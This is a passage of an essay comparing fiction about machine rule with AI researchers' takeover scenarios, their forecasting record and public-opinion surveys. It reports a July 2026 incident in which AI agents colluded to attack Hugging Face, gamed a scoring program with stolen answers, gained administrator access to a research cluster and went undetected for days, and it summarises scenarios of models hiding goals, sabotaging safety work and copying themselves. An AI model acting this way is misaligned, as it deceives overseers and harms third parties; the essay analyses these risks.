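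In thrillers, an informer often helps the investigator. Patel had expected real machines to produce informers too, because a conspiracy among many AI systems would collapse as soon as one of them told a human. A search of the records found between three and six cases in which an agent considered reporting what it had seen, but none did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part, but told nobody.

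### The weakness

A machine that plans better than every human ought to win quickly, so writers give it a weakness. Vulcan 3 is in one place, where its enemies can attack it. Cruder stories use an uploaded virus or an unanswerable paradox. But a superintelligence would, by definition, be at least as good as its opponents at finding its own weaknesses, so it would probably notice the flaw long before the hero does.

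AI systems that fall short of superintelligence do have serious flaws, but those flaws can make them more dangerous. The July agents raised false alarms, confidently predicted computer restarts that did not happen, and sometimes crashed themselves in experiments. Their biggest mistake was to believe that the scoring program would check their methods. This mistake did not help anyone defeat them. If they had known that it would not check, they could have handed in their stolen answers on the first day and would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face.

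The humans did not win by finding a clever weakness either. On 4 July, before the test began, heavy traffic from agents caused a system failure at OpenAI. The company investigated, found a security hole, and moved to a clean system, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The attack faded after about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

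### The moment of seizure

Colossus announces to the world that it has taken control. The announcement gives the plot a turning point and lets the characters know that their situation has changed. People who lose control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, might never have a single moment when they learn this.

The Hugging Face attack had a turning point. On 11 July, after one agent found a way in and another confirmed it, the proportion of active agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90. But the turning point became visible only when investigators later reconstructed the timeline. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says the attack went undetected for several days.

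Cotra thinks a takeover could begin in the same way. According to Platformer, she wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a takeover that would start inside an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden operation on the company's computers, bring newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the systems that monitor them. Platformer also cites OpenAI's statement that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July. Cotra's percentage is only an impression, and it depends on future agents being much more ambitious than these. Her scenario does not need a broadcast, though, and a machine that could take over quietly would have good reason to avoid one.

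### Good-story bias

In a 2002 paper on risks to human survival, Bostrom suggested that people judge how likely a future is partly by how well it would work as a story, a tendency he called good-story bias. Hardly anyone has seen a film in which humanity dies out without warning and nothing takes its place. Such a film would be dull, but that does not make this kind of extinction less likely than a few heroes fighting off an army of robots.

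Several plausible futures with AI would make poor novels. A company might notice that a model misbehaves, delay its release for three months and fix the training. Dozens of systems might each do moderate harm while courts argue about who is liable. A superintelligence might defeat everyone in an afternoon, before anyone had time to suspect it. A machine might seek power and fail because somebody ended its run for an unrelated reason. Correcting for good-story bias mainly removes the expectation of a last-minute rescue. It does not by itself make the future look safer or more dangerous, because the first of these outcomes is much better for humanity than the plot of *Colossus* and the third is much worse.

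People can also overcorrect by treating a scenario's resemblance to fiction as evidence that it won't happen, rather than as a reason to look for better evidence. Eden complains that critics of AI risk often attack the plots of films instead of researchers' arguments. After the METR report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that if someone had posted the same events as a story, readers would have dismissed it as "too on the nose".

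Christopher Noessel, a designer who writes about science fiction, made an unusually systematic comparison of stories with research in 2018. In Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI*, he went through films and television shows from *Metropolis* (1927) to 2017 and asked what each one implied people should do about AI. He found 35 such "takeaways", sometimes several in one film or show. He then collected manifestos from groups concerned with the future of AI, condensed them into a list of things researchers want done, and looked for items on either list that had no match on the other. He also averaged the critics' scores of the films and shows behind each takeaway.

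| Takeaway | Rank by frequency (of 35) | Average critics' score |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be useful servants | 1 | 71% |
| Evil people will use AI for evil | 2 | 60% |
| AI will seek to subjugate us | 3 | 68% |
| AI will be evil | 7 | 64% |
| AI will seek to eliminate humans | 14 | 55% |
| AI will pursue its goal unreasonably | 23 | 60% |
| Several AIs will balance one another | 24 | 85% |
| AI will resist changes to its goals | 25 | 53% |
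| AI will interpret instructions in surprising ways | 26 | 52% |

The machine that wants to rule ranks near the top, while the ideas closest to the research on misalignment are in the bottom half. In much of that research, the danger comes from an agent that takes its goal too far or refuses to let anyone change it. Good-story bias would predict roughly this ranking. Many of the researchers' demands, such as better liability law, new ways to measure AI's effects, and partnerships between researchers and legislators, would also be hard to film. Noessel excused film-makers from showing the design of AI because it is "just not cinegenic".

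The review scores fit less well with the theory that writers repeat whatever makes the best story. If they did, the most common takeaways should be the best reviewed. But shows in which AIs balance one another were reviewed very well and are rare, while shows about evil people using AI are common and were reviewed no better than those about unreasonable goals. Fashion also matters, because a fixed need for drama cannot explain why the themes changed over time. Noessel labels the 1960s to the 1980s an era of fears about "techno-authoritarianism", and stories in later periods turned to plain evil and then to deception.

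The comparison is also rough, as Noessel admits. He assigned the takeaways himself, and someone else might have assigned them differently. He counted a long television series the same as a single film. Some averages probably rest on very few shows, and one successful series, *Black Mirror*, may have raised several of them. He did not cover novels, and he chose and summarised the manifestos himself.

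Noessel treated machine rule as at least partly realistic. He matched "AI will seek to subjugate us" with two of the researchers' demands, that an AI should not do things people do not want, and that the goals of a very capable AI should agree with ours. A machine might be able to take power even if the thriller is wrong about why it would.

### What writers saw early

Novelists wrote about machines with conflicting instructions long before language models existed. Williamson's humanoids must both obey people and guard them from harm. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL, must hide the mission's purpose from a crew it is supposed to be truthful with. Like the humanoids, HAL doesn't want power for its own sake, but the conflict makes it unreliable, and it starts killing the astronauts when they plan to disconnect it.

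OpenAI gave many of its agents a similar conflict by accident. It instructed them to find an answer and to use only one particular weakness to do so, and in the impossible exercises they could not do both. Cotra said their training had made them very persistent even when a task looked hopeless. Most of the agents that joined the message board gave up the rule about method and kept trying for the score. Cotra and her colleagues found no particular evidence that the subject of hacking was to blame, and OpenAI has described an agent that broke out of its enclosure during an impossible biology task.

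Fiction also anticipated resistance to shutdown. Noessel's list of researchers' demands includes that people should be able to correct or unplug an AI without retaliation, and *Colossus* is about what happens when they can't. Asimov's Machines protected themselves as a means to another goal in 1950, 58 years before Omohundro described a chess robot that would do the same.

Some of the July agents followed that reasoning to a conclusion much less common in thrillers, and risked or ended their own runs in experiments that could only help the others. Most of these agents had little time left or believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so staying active was worth little to them. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another, which had invented one of the risky experiments, backed out when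 its own turn came because it calculated that the danger to its score outweighed the benefit.

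## Stories written by AI researchers

Many AI researchers think films and thrillers mislead people about AI. When Stanford University invited eleven filmmakers and researchers to write scenes together, it barred them from making AI a threat or writing about whether AI is a person, according to Stanford HAI's *Stories for the Future 2024* (2025). Other researchers think AI is a threat that novelists describe badly, and some have written their own stories. A research scenario is a story that AI researchers or forecasters write to show how a development might unfold.

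AI researchers write stories partly because general claims are hard to check. The claim that a superintelligence would find some way to take control omits the details a doubter most wants to know, such as who gives the machine access and why nobody stops it. A writer who has to fill in those steps may discover that one of them makes no sense. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has published fiction since 2023, writes in *Stories* that he values the form because it "forces concreteness".

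AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to test optimistic and pessimistic views of that future by having people write stories about it. According to its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), participants write a short future history, ask others to criticise its realism, and revise it until the objections subside. The invitation to a workshop that June, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, said that the stories needed no literary merit and that people could come just to criticise.

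The best-known research scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The team started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. They threw away whole drafts, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They say they had no ending in mind when they wrote the first of their two endings, whereas a thriller writer usually needs one. But they wanted people to enjoy the result, so the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it, and the team credits him with "the fun parts of the story".

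### How the machines gain power

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with the tale of the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company. The Omegas build an AI called Prometheus that is good at designing better versions of itself, and they keep it isolated from the internet. It earns them money from online piecework, then from animated films and inventions sold through front companies. They use the money to start news channels, which win people's trust with good reporting and then promote the Omegas' political programme. Politicians who support the programme win elections in one country after another, national governments lose importance, and the Omegas end up running the world. Prometheus never disobeys its owners in this version, so the danger comes from them, and Tegmark does not reveal what they plan to do.

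Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021 for the AI Impacts workshop. No machine in the story seeks power. Companies and political campaigns use AI to choose what people see online, measure their reactions, and adjust the content until it changes their opinions. These systems are expensive to build, so small websites borrow them from large companies and accept their political slant. People gradually sort themselves into a few enormous camps, each with its own censorship and propaganda. The story ends in 2026, before any machine in it can take over.

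He continued the story with four co-authors in *AI 2027*, which some politicians have read. An American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and by September 2027 it has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 working at about 50 times human speed. The company rewarded Agent-4 mostly for succeeding at tasks, and could reward honesty only where it was able to check it. As a result, Agent-4 wants to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It plans to design the next model to serve its own goals instead of the company's.

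An older model that monitors Agent-4 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. OpenBrain's safety researchers want to stop using Agent-4, but they have no proof, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and the government puts the company's AI throughout the military and the civil service. The AI uses the race with China to justify each expansion of its role, builds up an army of robots, and kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down, and researchers catch Agent-4 lying. The committee later controls an obedient superintelligence, which puts the committee in much the same position as the Omegas, though it mostly uses its power well.

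Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell the story of an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company sets Sable to work on difficult mathematics problems, and Sable concludes that it could get more of what it wants if people did not control it. It secretly copies itself to other computers, makes money, and persuades, pays or blackmails people into helping it. Later it releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors need AI to find treatments and to do the work of the dead, so they give Sable more computers and more responsibility. It never runs for office or announces that it is in charge. The remaining people die once Sable no longer needs them.

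| Machine | Motive | Number of agents | Role of government | Visibility | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Does what its owners ask | One system | Loses power to the Omegas' movement | Secret | A small group of people rules the world |
| Propaganda systems of "What 2026 Looks Like" | None of their own | Many, with rival owners | Regulates them patchily | Public, though people may not notice their effects | Stops before a takeover |
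| Agent-4 and its successor | Research, growth and influence | Hundreds of thousands of copies | Supervises, then deploys them | A leak reveals the danger, but not the final plan | Everyone dies, or a committee takes control |
| Sable | Goals that training produced by accident | Many copies | Comes to depend on it | Hidden | Everyone dies |
| Colossus (thriller) | To run the world better than people do | One, then two together | Gives it the missiles | Announces its rule | It rules over the survivors |
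| Solomon (thriller) | To save humanity | One | Pools national powers in one elected post | Public candidate, secret crimes | It wins the election |

Colossus and Solomon both want to govern people, supposedly for people's own good. Agent-4 and Sable care about people only while people can help or hinder them, so they seek political power only for a time. This follows from instrumental convergence, but it also removes much of what makes machine rule interesting in novels, such as the question of whether life under the machine might be better.

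The researchers still use some conventions of fiction. *AI 2027* has a whistleblower, a newspaper scoop and a close vote at the decisive moment. Tegmark's story follows a small band of conspirators, as many thrillers do. These details may be plausible, but a good storyteller would have reasons to include them even if they were not.

### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky criticized the use of stories as evidence in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". He had found that people often responded to his arguments about AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Using fictional evidence means treating an invented event as if it had been observed. For example, someone might argue that a computer would want to rule us because Colossus did, even though Colossus did what its author, D. F. Jones, decided it would do.

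Few people openly treat fiction as evidence, but Yudkowsky thought that stories could distort people's thinking even when everyone knew they were fiction. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* and corrects for its unrealistic parts will probably still imagine a future too much like the film. They will also have focused on one possibility without any evidence that it deserved more attention than thousands of others. A novelist also has to decide whether an event happens, and can't just give it a 30 per cent chance as a forecaster can.

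Eighteen years later Yudkowsky co-wrote the story of Sable. He and Soares defend writing it by arguing that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. Someone who plays chess against the best computer program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise claim to know that a misaligned superintelligence would win, and they offer Sable's plan only as an example of how.

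This is consistent with the 2007 essay if the case for the outcome comes from the rest of the book, where Yudkowsky and Soares make it directly. The story gives an example for people who cannot imagine how a computer program could hurt anyone. But a reader who becomes convinced of the danger mainly because Sable's plan seems clever has made the mistake Yudkowsky warned about.

### Ten likely steps

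A story can consist entirely of likely events and still be unlikely to come true. Suppose we reduce the darker ending of *AI 2027* to ten steps and give each an 80 per cent chance, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. The whole ending would then have about an 11 per cent chance. The 80 per cent figure is only for illustration.

| Step | Chance that the story is still on course |
|---|---|
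| 1. AI takes over the writing of software | 80% |
| 2. It then greatly speeds up AI research | 64% |
| 3. The research produces a superintelligence | 51% |
| 4. The superintelligence has goals its makers did not intend | 41% |
| 5. It hides them | 33% |
| 6. The company finds only inconclusive evidence | 26% |
| 7. Fear of a rival keeps the company going | 21% |
| 8. The government deploys the AI widely | 17% |
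| 9. The AI gets enough robots to manage without people | 13% |
| 10. It kills them | 11% |

If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance. A reader who slightly overestimates the chance of every step will greatly overestimate the chance of the whole story. If each step had a 90 per cent chance, the whole story would have a 35 per cent chance, and at 70 per cent per step it would have less than 3 per cent. Each step would need a chance of about 98 per cent for the whole story to reach 80 per cent.

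A well-written story makes it hard to notice that the whole sequence of events becomes less likely with each added step. A reader at the eighth step imagines that the first seven have happened and asks only whether the eighth would follow. They can reasonably answer "probably" at each of ten steps without working out how likely it is that all ten happen.

Adding details can make a story seem more likely, although each one is another thing that could be wrong. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though its scenario required both the break and an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason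 for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

*AI 2027* contains many specific details. In July 2027, for example, 25 per cent of the public approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove. Figures like these show that the scenario takes public opinion into account, and readers can check them later, but they can also make a guess look like a research finding.

### One path among many

Kokotajlo and colleagues know that their whole story is unlikely to happen as written, and describe it as one of many possible futures. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they compare predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They still wrote out a strategy, because leaving it out would have lost much of the value of the exercise. They also invited readers to rewrite the story from the point where they thought it first went wrong, and offered prizes for the best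 versions.

A story's ending can be much more probable than the story itself, because many different stories can lead to the same ending. Suppose that twenty stories end in an AI takeover, each has a 2 per cent chance, and no two of them can both happen. The chance of a takeover is then at least 40 per cent, even though each story is far-fetched. Many events in *AI 2027* are also unnecessary to its outcome. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, but Agent-4 could still turn out to be misaligned if the theft failed.

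However, all the stories may depend on the same few premises. A takeover of this kind requires that somebody builds a superintelligence, that it has goals its makers did not intend, and that nobody corrects or contains it in time. If each of these has a 60 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of a takeover is at most about 22 per cent, however many routes a novelist could invent. Most of the disagreement about AI takeover is over premises like these, so adding more stories does not settle it.

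The stronger defence of a detailed story is that it exposes its assumptions, so readers can check them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models begin in March 2027 to reason in a form that people cannot read, which later helps Agent-4 hide its plans. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if AI still reasons mostly in honest English when it automates research, their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". But the agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned in plain words and still went undetected for days, so readable reasoning may help less than the scenario suggests unless somebody is reading it.

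When a story describes a single path in detail, people remember it and forget the others. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, instead presents five scenarios with two endings each, varying how fast AI improves and whether one organisation or several control it. This makes it harder to mistake one story for the forecast, but ten endings leave less room to work out each in detail. AI Impacts also hoped that a large collection of stories would reduce bias, but it admitted that it had no systematic way of choosing which stories people would write, so the collection could be unrepresentative even if criticism made each story more realistic.

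### How *AI 2027* has fared

In February 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published its first results from grading the story's predictions, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). On the quantitative measures, real progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, so a change that takes ten months in the story would take about fifteen in reality.

The scenario's errors went in both directions. It predicted that AI would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The scenario put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was at most about two months. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses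 a survey in which other forecasters, like Kokotajlo's team, overestimated AI's performance on SWE-bench and underestimated AI companies' revenue.

Averaging all the individual predictions gave the AI Futures Project a more favourable figure, 75 per cent, but nearly half of them were about computing power, so it averaged by category instead. It also judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace, but some of these were easy because they described things that were already true in April 2025.

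Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. At 75 per cent, AI would take over programming in mid-2027, meaning that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the story, this happens in March. The increase from 65 per cent is partly because the team dropped some older predictions from the measurement, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where the scenario had been too optimistic about AI.

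Everything in the plot after early 2027 depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is among the hardest things to measure. For programming alone, a study by METR suggested that AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low. In an April 2026 company survey, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about four times, and Kokotajlo's best guess is two times. The project has also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began, so on this measure real progress is well behind the plot.

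### What the critics say

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long criticism of the forecasting model behind the scenario. One version of the model assumed that each doubling in the length of programming tasks AI can handle takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. The total never exceeds 40 months, so the model predicts AI that can handle tasks of any length within that time, almost regardless of how capable it is at the start. Titotal saw little evidence for this assumption and also noticed that a published graph did not match the model. The team corrected the graph, and changes to its model in July 2025 pushed its median estimate about a year and a half later. By 2026 the team was also using other forecasting methods.

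Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were already somewhat later. The date matters less than it seems, because a takeover in 2032 could follow the same plot.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* on a more basic level. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and public institutions are slow to adopt new tools and real tasks are messier than tests. They could accept much of the *AI 2027* story up to the end of 2026, which is fairly ordinary, and still reject the explosive change that follows. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast is much less grounded after 2026, so accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 are only weak evidence for the later ones.

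Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found that the papers made bold claims with little support and often described AI in human terms, and that few considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. They collected the papers in September 2024, so their criticism is not about *AI 2027*. The point about neglecting politics and companies applies poorly to that story, since much of it concerns officials, executives and the competition between two states. Their complaint about unstated assumptions applies better. In the slowdown ending, for example, the American government gets rival companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power within weeks of the vote, which assumes that no court or shareholder delays the deal.

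### The political plot

The grades mostly measure the speed of technical progress and investment. Hardly any of the political plot takes place in 2025, and most of it is still in the future, including the theft of the model, the leak and the committee's vote. Even a perfect score so far would be weak evidence of whether a government would give an untrustworthy AI control of its army.

Two of the story's political predictions can now be checked, and neither has done well. In the story, China's leader begins to nationalise the country's AI research in mid-2026 and directs most new chips to a single site. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* calls this section "more of a miss", although the story was roughly right that Chinese models would be several months behind American ones. The team's largest error was in predicting public attention to AI. The team suspects it chose a poor survey question, since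 AI seems to be a bigger issue than a year ago. In the story, public anger helps bring about the vote to slow down, so the darker ending becomes somewhat more likely if people care less than the story assumes.

Kokotajlo's earlier story, "What 2026 Looks Like", has a similar record. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says that a reader who missed the story's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Alexander co-wrote the sequel, so he is not a neutral judge, but Kokotajlo did foresee AI that reasons step by step, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American controls on chip exports. The export controls were a correct prediction about politics, but Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda, the main way AI affects politics in the story, has been less effective than he feared.

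The story's predictions about the machine's motives are harder to grade than those about technology or politics. As a reader commented under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, nobody can score the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Something did go wrong in July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Some of them sacrificed their own runs for the others, an unexpected resemblance to the story, in which individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being shut down but the collective tries to survive and gain influence. But the agents were only trying to pass a test, so the attack supports the story's account of how copies might cooperate more than its account of what goals they would have.

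The team's next scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the agreement would let several companies in several countries continue slowly while each side checks on the other. Like a prediction with ten steps, a plan that needs ten things to go right will probably fail at one of them, but the people carrying it out can change the plan when that happens.

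## What public opinion shows, and what can be inferred from stories

The AI Futures Project's largest error was about how much attention the public would give AI, and governments would find it hard to keep to a slow path like the one in *AI 2040* without public support. So it matters what people who do not study AI believe about machines and power, and novels may offer some evidence. Most novelists want to please readers more than they want to forecast, so their books are weak predictions but might be good evidence about their readers.

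The argument from stories to beliefs has three steps:

1. Audiences decide which stories succeed.
2. They prefer stories that fit what they already find plausible or frightening.
3. So the features that keep recurring in successful stories reveal public intuitions.

Novels from *Colossus* to *Artificial Wisdom* feature a machine that nobody can remove. Readers may keep accepting this idea because they already suspect that a powerful machine would be hard to get rid of, but the stories are weaker evidence of that suspicion than they seem.

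### Who chooses the stories

Readers choose only among the stories that editors and publishers have already accepted. The psychic powers in the novel version of "With Folded Hands", for example, were the editor's idea. The human resistance in that novel mostly reflects one editor's taste, but someone counting novels in which humans resist the machines might take it as a sign of public optimism. Self-publishing weakens this selection, and *Artificial Wisdom* presumably found some readers that way before Random House took it on.

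The stories people remember are also not always the ones audiences chose at the time. Few people saw the film of *Colossus* in 1970, but it is now one of the best-known stories of machine rule. Critics, programmers and other writers probably did more than the original audience to keep it known. Fans did choose *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* for a Hugo Award, but they were a small group and were probably more interested in computers than most people.

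Films and television reach far more people than novels do. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analyses a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, which the polling company Ipsos carried out in July 2019. Forty per cent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, slightly fewer than named social media or television reports. Novels were not among the five most common sources. A novel can still influence people who haven't read it, through adaptations and imitations, but the people who make those choose what to keep from the novel.

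### Why a feature recurs

The second step is mistaken because people can enjoy a story without believing it. People who don't believe in ghosts still read ghost stories. Readers may choose a thriller for its pace, hero or cover, and they can like Heinlein's Mike without approving of computers that rig elections.

Writers also copy one another. Suppose twenty successful novels contain a computer that nobody can switch off. If the writers each thought of it separately and readers liked it every time, the novels would be fairly good evidence about readers. If nineteen of the writers took the idea from the twentieth, the novels would mainly show that readers put up with a convention. They would still be some evidence of what readers like, since publishers eventually stop buying what readers are tired of.

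A feature of these stories is better evidence of public opinion if the drama does not need it. Thriller writers would have their villains explain themselves whatever the public thought of computers, so the genre's many confessions are almost no evidence of public opinion. The competence of fictional machine rulers may be more informative. A thriller could work well with a cruel and stupid computer, but Asimov's Machines abolish famine, Nayler's Prime Ministers balance budgets, and Solomon has a serious plan for the climate. Writers who keep giving the machine a good case probably expect their readers to feel its attraction. This evidence is still mixed, because a ruler with something to offer also makes a better story by giving the hero a harder choice.

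Finding the same feature in storytelling traditions that had little contact with one another would help, but such traditions are now hard to find. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) reports what people in France, India, Japan and the United States said when asked about stories of AI in war. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named works from popular culture, mostly films, and those named most often, such as *Robot* and *Ra.One*, have plots similar to English-language stories of machine revolt. Very few respondents in any country described a story peculiar to their own culture. One Indian respondent, however, objected that local audiences prefer "human power stories".

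Changes over time are perhaps the best evidence that stories follow public worries, because the needs of a thriller change little from decade to decade. Fictional machines took charge of nuclear missiles in the 1960s, spread through networks around 1980, and now offer to deal with the climate. But readers had good reason to worry about war, surveillance and the climate without any machine ruler, so the machines may only have been a way of writing about those worries.

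### Machines as stand-ins for human rulers

On this rival reading, the machine represents people who already have power, such as officials, military planners, dictators and the owners of technology companies. Bode and colleagues note that Western films regularly use exaggerated, futuristic AI to tell stories about present-day politics and society. If novelists do the same, their books about machine rulers show much more about what readers think of governments than about what they think of computers.

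Sims argues that Asimov's and Philip K. Dick's stories are about control more than competence. He connects them to ordinary political disputes about how strong a central government should be and how much "impersonal bureaucracy we can stomach".

*Vulcan's Hammer* supports him. The rebel leader's daughter asks Jason Dill, the head of the world government, whether he really believes that a machine is better than a man. The question flusters the usually calm Dill, and he bars her from school so that she cannot unsettle the other children. Any official of a one-party state might treat a child who doubted the party in the same way. When the director William Barris joins the rebels, they agree that people should use machines only as instruments and that the labouring class should have a share in politics. Destroying the computer does nothing to achieve the second aim, so the rebels also oppose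 the people who ran the system.

Asimov's "Franchise" works as a satire of opinion polling, which was already a business when he wrote the story. In the last sentence, the citizens of the "Electronic Democracy" exercise "its" franchise through the one man the computer questions. Sims reads "its", where "their" would be expected, as a deliberate sign that the choice belongs to the machine.

Sims also suggests that a machine ruler can stand for any leader voters see as alien. Writing in 2016, he compares the fear of being governed by a computer with many white Americans' reaction to Barack Obama, and with Richard Condon's *The Manchurian Candidate*, a novel about a brainwashed assassin and a plot to take the presidency. If he is right, a reader's unease about Solomon could come from a general dislike of outsiders. He is discussing American politics, though, and it is unclear how well the comparison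 applies to the British novel *Colossus* or the Soviet novel *World Soul*.

One way to separate the two readings is to replace the machine with a human and see how much of the plot still works. A party chairman with a secret police force could do most of what Vulcan 3 does. PresiBot, in Pedro Domingos's *2040*, is a faulty product, and the satire is aimed at the company behind it. But the President in *Colossus* would never have given a general irrevocable control of his missiles. Williamson's humanoids would also be hard to replace, because human guardians would get tired, make exceptions and eventually want to leave. Williamson himself traced the story's mood to his childhood, so a critic who insisted on a political meaning would have to reject his account.

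The parts of a plot that would not work with a human dictator in place of the machine are the best evidence of what readers think about machines in particular. They include a ruler that never dies, can be everywhere at once, or reasons in ways nobody can follow. For example, people can usually expect to outlive a human dictator, even one as ruthless as Colossus.

If the machine in these stories mostly stands for human power, people asked directly about AI should worry mainly about who controls it. If they fear the machine itself, they should worry about AI that acts on its own. A reader could easily fear both the machine and the people behind it.

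### What people fear when somebody asks them

Much of the survey research on this question starts from a classification of stories. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, researchers at Cambridge, reviewed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, mostly in English, and found four hopes and four fears about AI.

| Hope | Corresponding fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI gives people longer and healthier lives | Inhumanity: people leave their bodies behind and lose their humanity |
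| Ease: AI does the work | Obsolescence: people without work lose their sense of purpose |
| Gratification: AI provides friendship or romance | Alienation: people stop dealing with one another |
| Dominance: AI protects or extends a favoured way of life | Uprising: AI escapes human control and sets out to destroy humanity |

"Dominance" is a confusing label here because it refers to people using AI to gain an advantage over others, for example with smarter weapons. The fear that machines will dominate people comes under "uprising".

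In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) put these eight ideas to a nationally representative sample of the British public. People were most familiar with the ideas about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only two of the eight, including the hope that AI will make life easier, raised more excitement than concern. Four of the ideas were meant to be hopeful, so at least two of the hopes worried people more than they excited them.

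It is also uncertain what people in the survey had in mind. Only 42 per cent could give a plausible definition of AI, and 25 per cent thought it meant robots. The question about uprising said that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us". Someone picturing a robot army would find this worrying, and so would someone picturing a program that decides who gets a mortgage.

Cave and Dihal's classification leaves out most of the machines in this history. Its uprising category ends in the destruction of humanity, but Asimov's Machines, Nayler's Prime Ministers and Solomon all want to keep people alive and look after them. A survey based on the eight categories can measure whether people fear rebellion, but it has no obvious place for the fear of a caring ruler that nobody can remove.

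Bode and colleagues adapted four of the eight ideas to weapons. YouGov put their questions to about 510 people in each of the four countries in December 2022 and January 2023. The researchers defined uprising as the overthrow of humanity by "a malevolent super-intelligence", a much more dramatic event than the one in the British survey. Most respondents were familiar with this story. But when asked which story had influenced them most, respondents in all four countries most often chose the one about smarter weapons. Uprising came second everywhere except Japan. In Japan, 34 per cent said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9 per cent in India.

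When Bode and colleagues asked respondents what the familiar stories overlooked, people in several countries, especially the United States, mentioned the danger of people with bad intentions. One American wrote that "one powerful person having control" of such AI could be very dangerous. A French respondent expected malicious use because a few people are always hungry for power. Others worried that the technology would malfunction. Bode and colleagues conclude that the *Terminator* image may have less influence than researchers often assume.

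These answers only moderately favour the reading in which machine rulers stand for human ones, because the survey was about weapons, which naturally make people think of enemies and warmongers. Some respondents did express the other fear, including a French one who was afraid that AI would "surpass its creators". Many had no opinion. When asked what the stories left out, 43 per cent of Japanese respondents and 31 per cent of French respondents wrote that they did not know.

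Survey responses from India make it hard to infer fear from stories, because they suggest that people can know the story of the murderous machine well and still feel positive about AI. Indian respondents were among the most familiar with all four ideas, yet they were the most favourable to military AI. In the 2019 survey by Kelley and colleagues, only 9 per cent of Indians expressed worry when asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, compared with 30 to 33 per cent of Australians, Canadians, Americans and French people. The true gap may be smaller, because Indian survey panels have a reputation for giving the answers they think researchers want, and the online samples in India leaned towards city dwellers.

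### Loss of control and extinction

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) provides data for comparing the two kinds of fear on subjects other than war. In the study, 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them working in Germany, rated 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each one was and how good or bad it would be, and their answers were converted to a scale from −100 to +100.

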